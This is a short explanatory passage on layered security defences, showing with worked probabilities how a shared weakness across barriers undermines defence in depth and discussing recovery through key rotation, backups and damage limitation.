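Layers of defence help most if no single attack can defeat them all. Suppose each of three barriers has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. If there is also a 5% chance that some unknown attack defeats all three at once, that figure rises to about 5.1%, and a fourth barrier with the same weakness would hardly reduce it. On a cloud server, seemingly separate layers such as encryption, access controls and virtual machines may all depend on the same processor. A second machine of a different design, or a person who has to approve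 an action on paper, is less likely to share their weaknesses.

Defenders can plan for recovery without predicting how an attacker will get in, but recovery depends on somebody noticing the attack and on the damage being reversible. Operators can partly protect against undetected theft by replacing keys on a fixed schedule, so that a stolen key soon stops working. A company can restore deleted files from a backup, but it can't restore the secrecy of a stolen design. For irreversible harm, such as the release of a dangerous pathogen, a recovery plan can only limit the damage.
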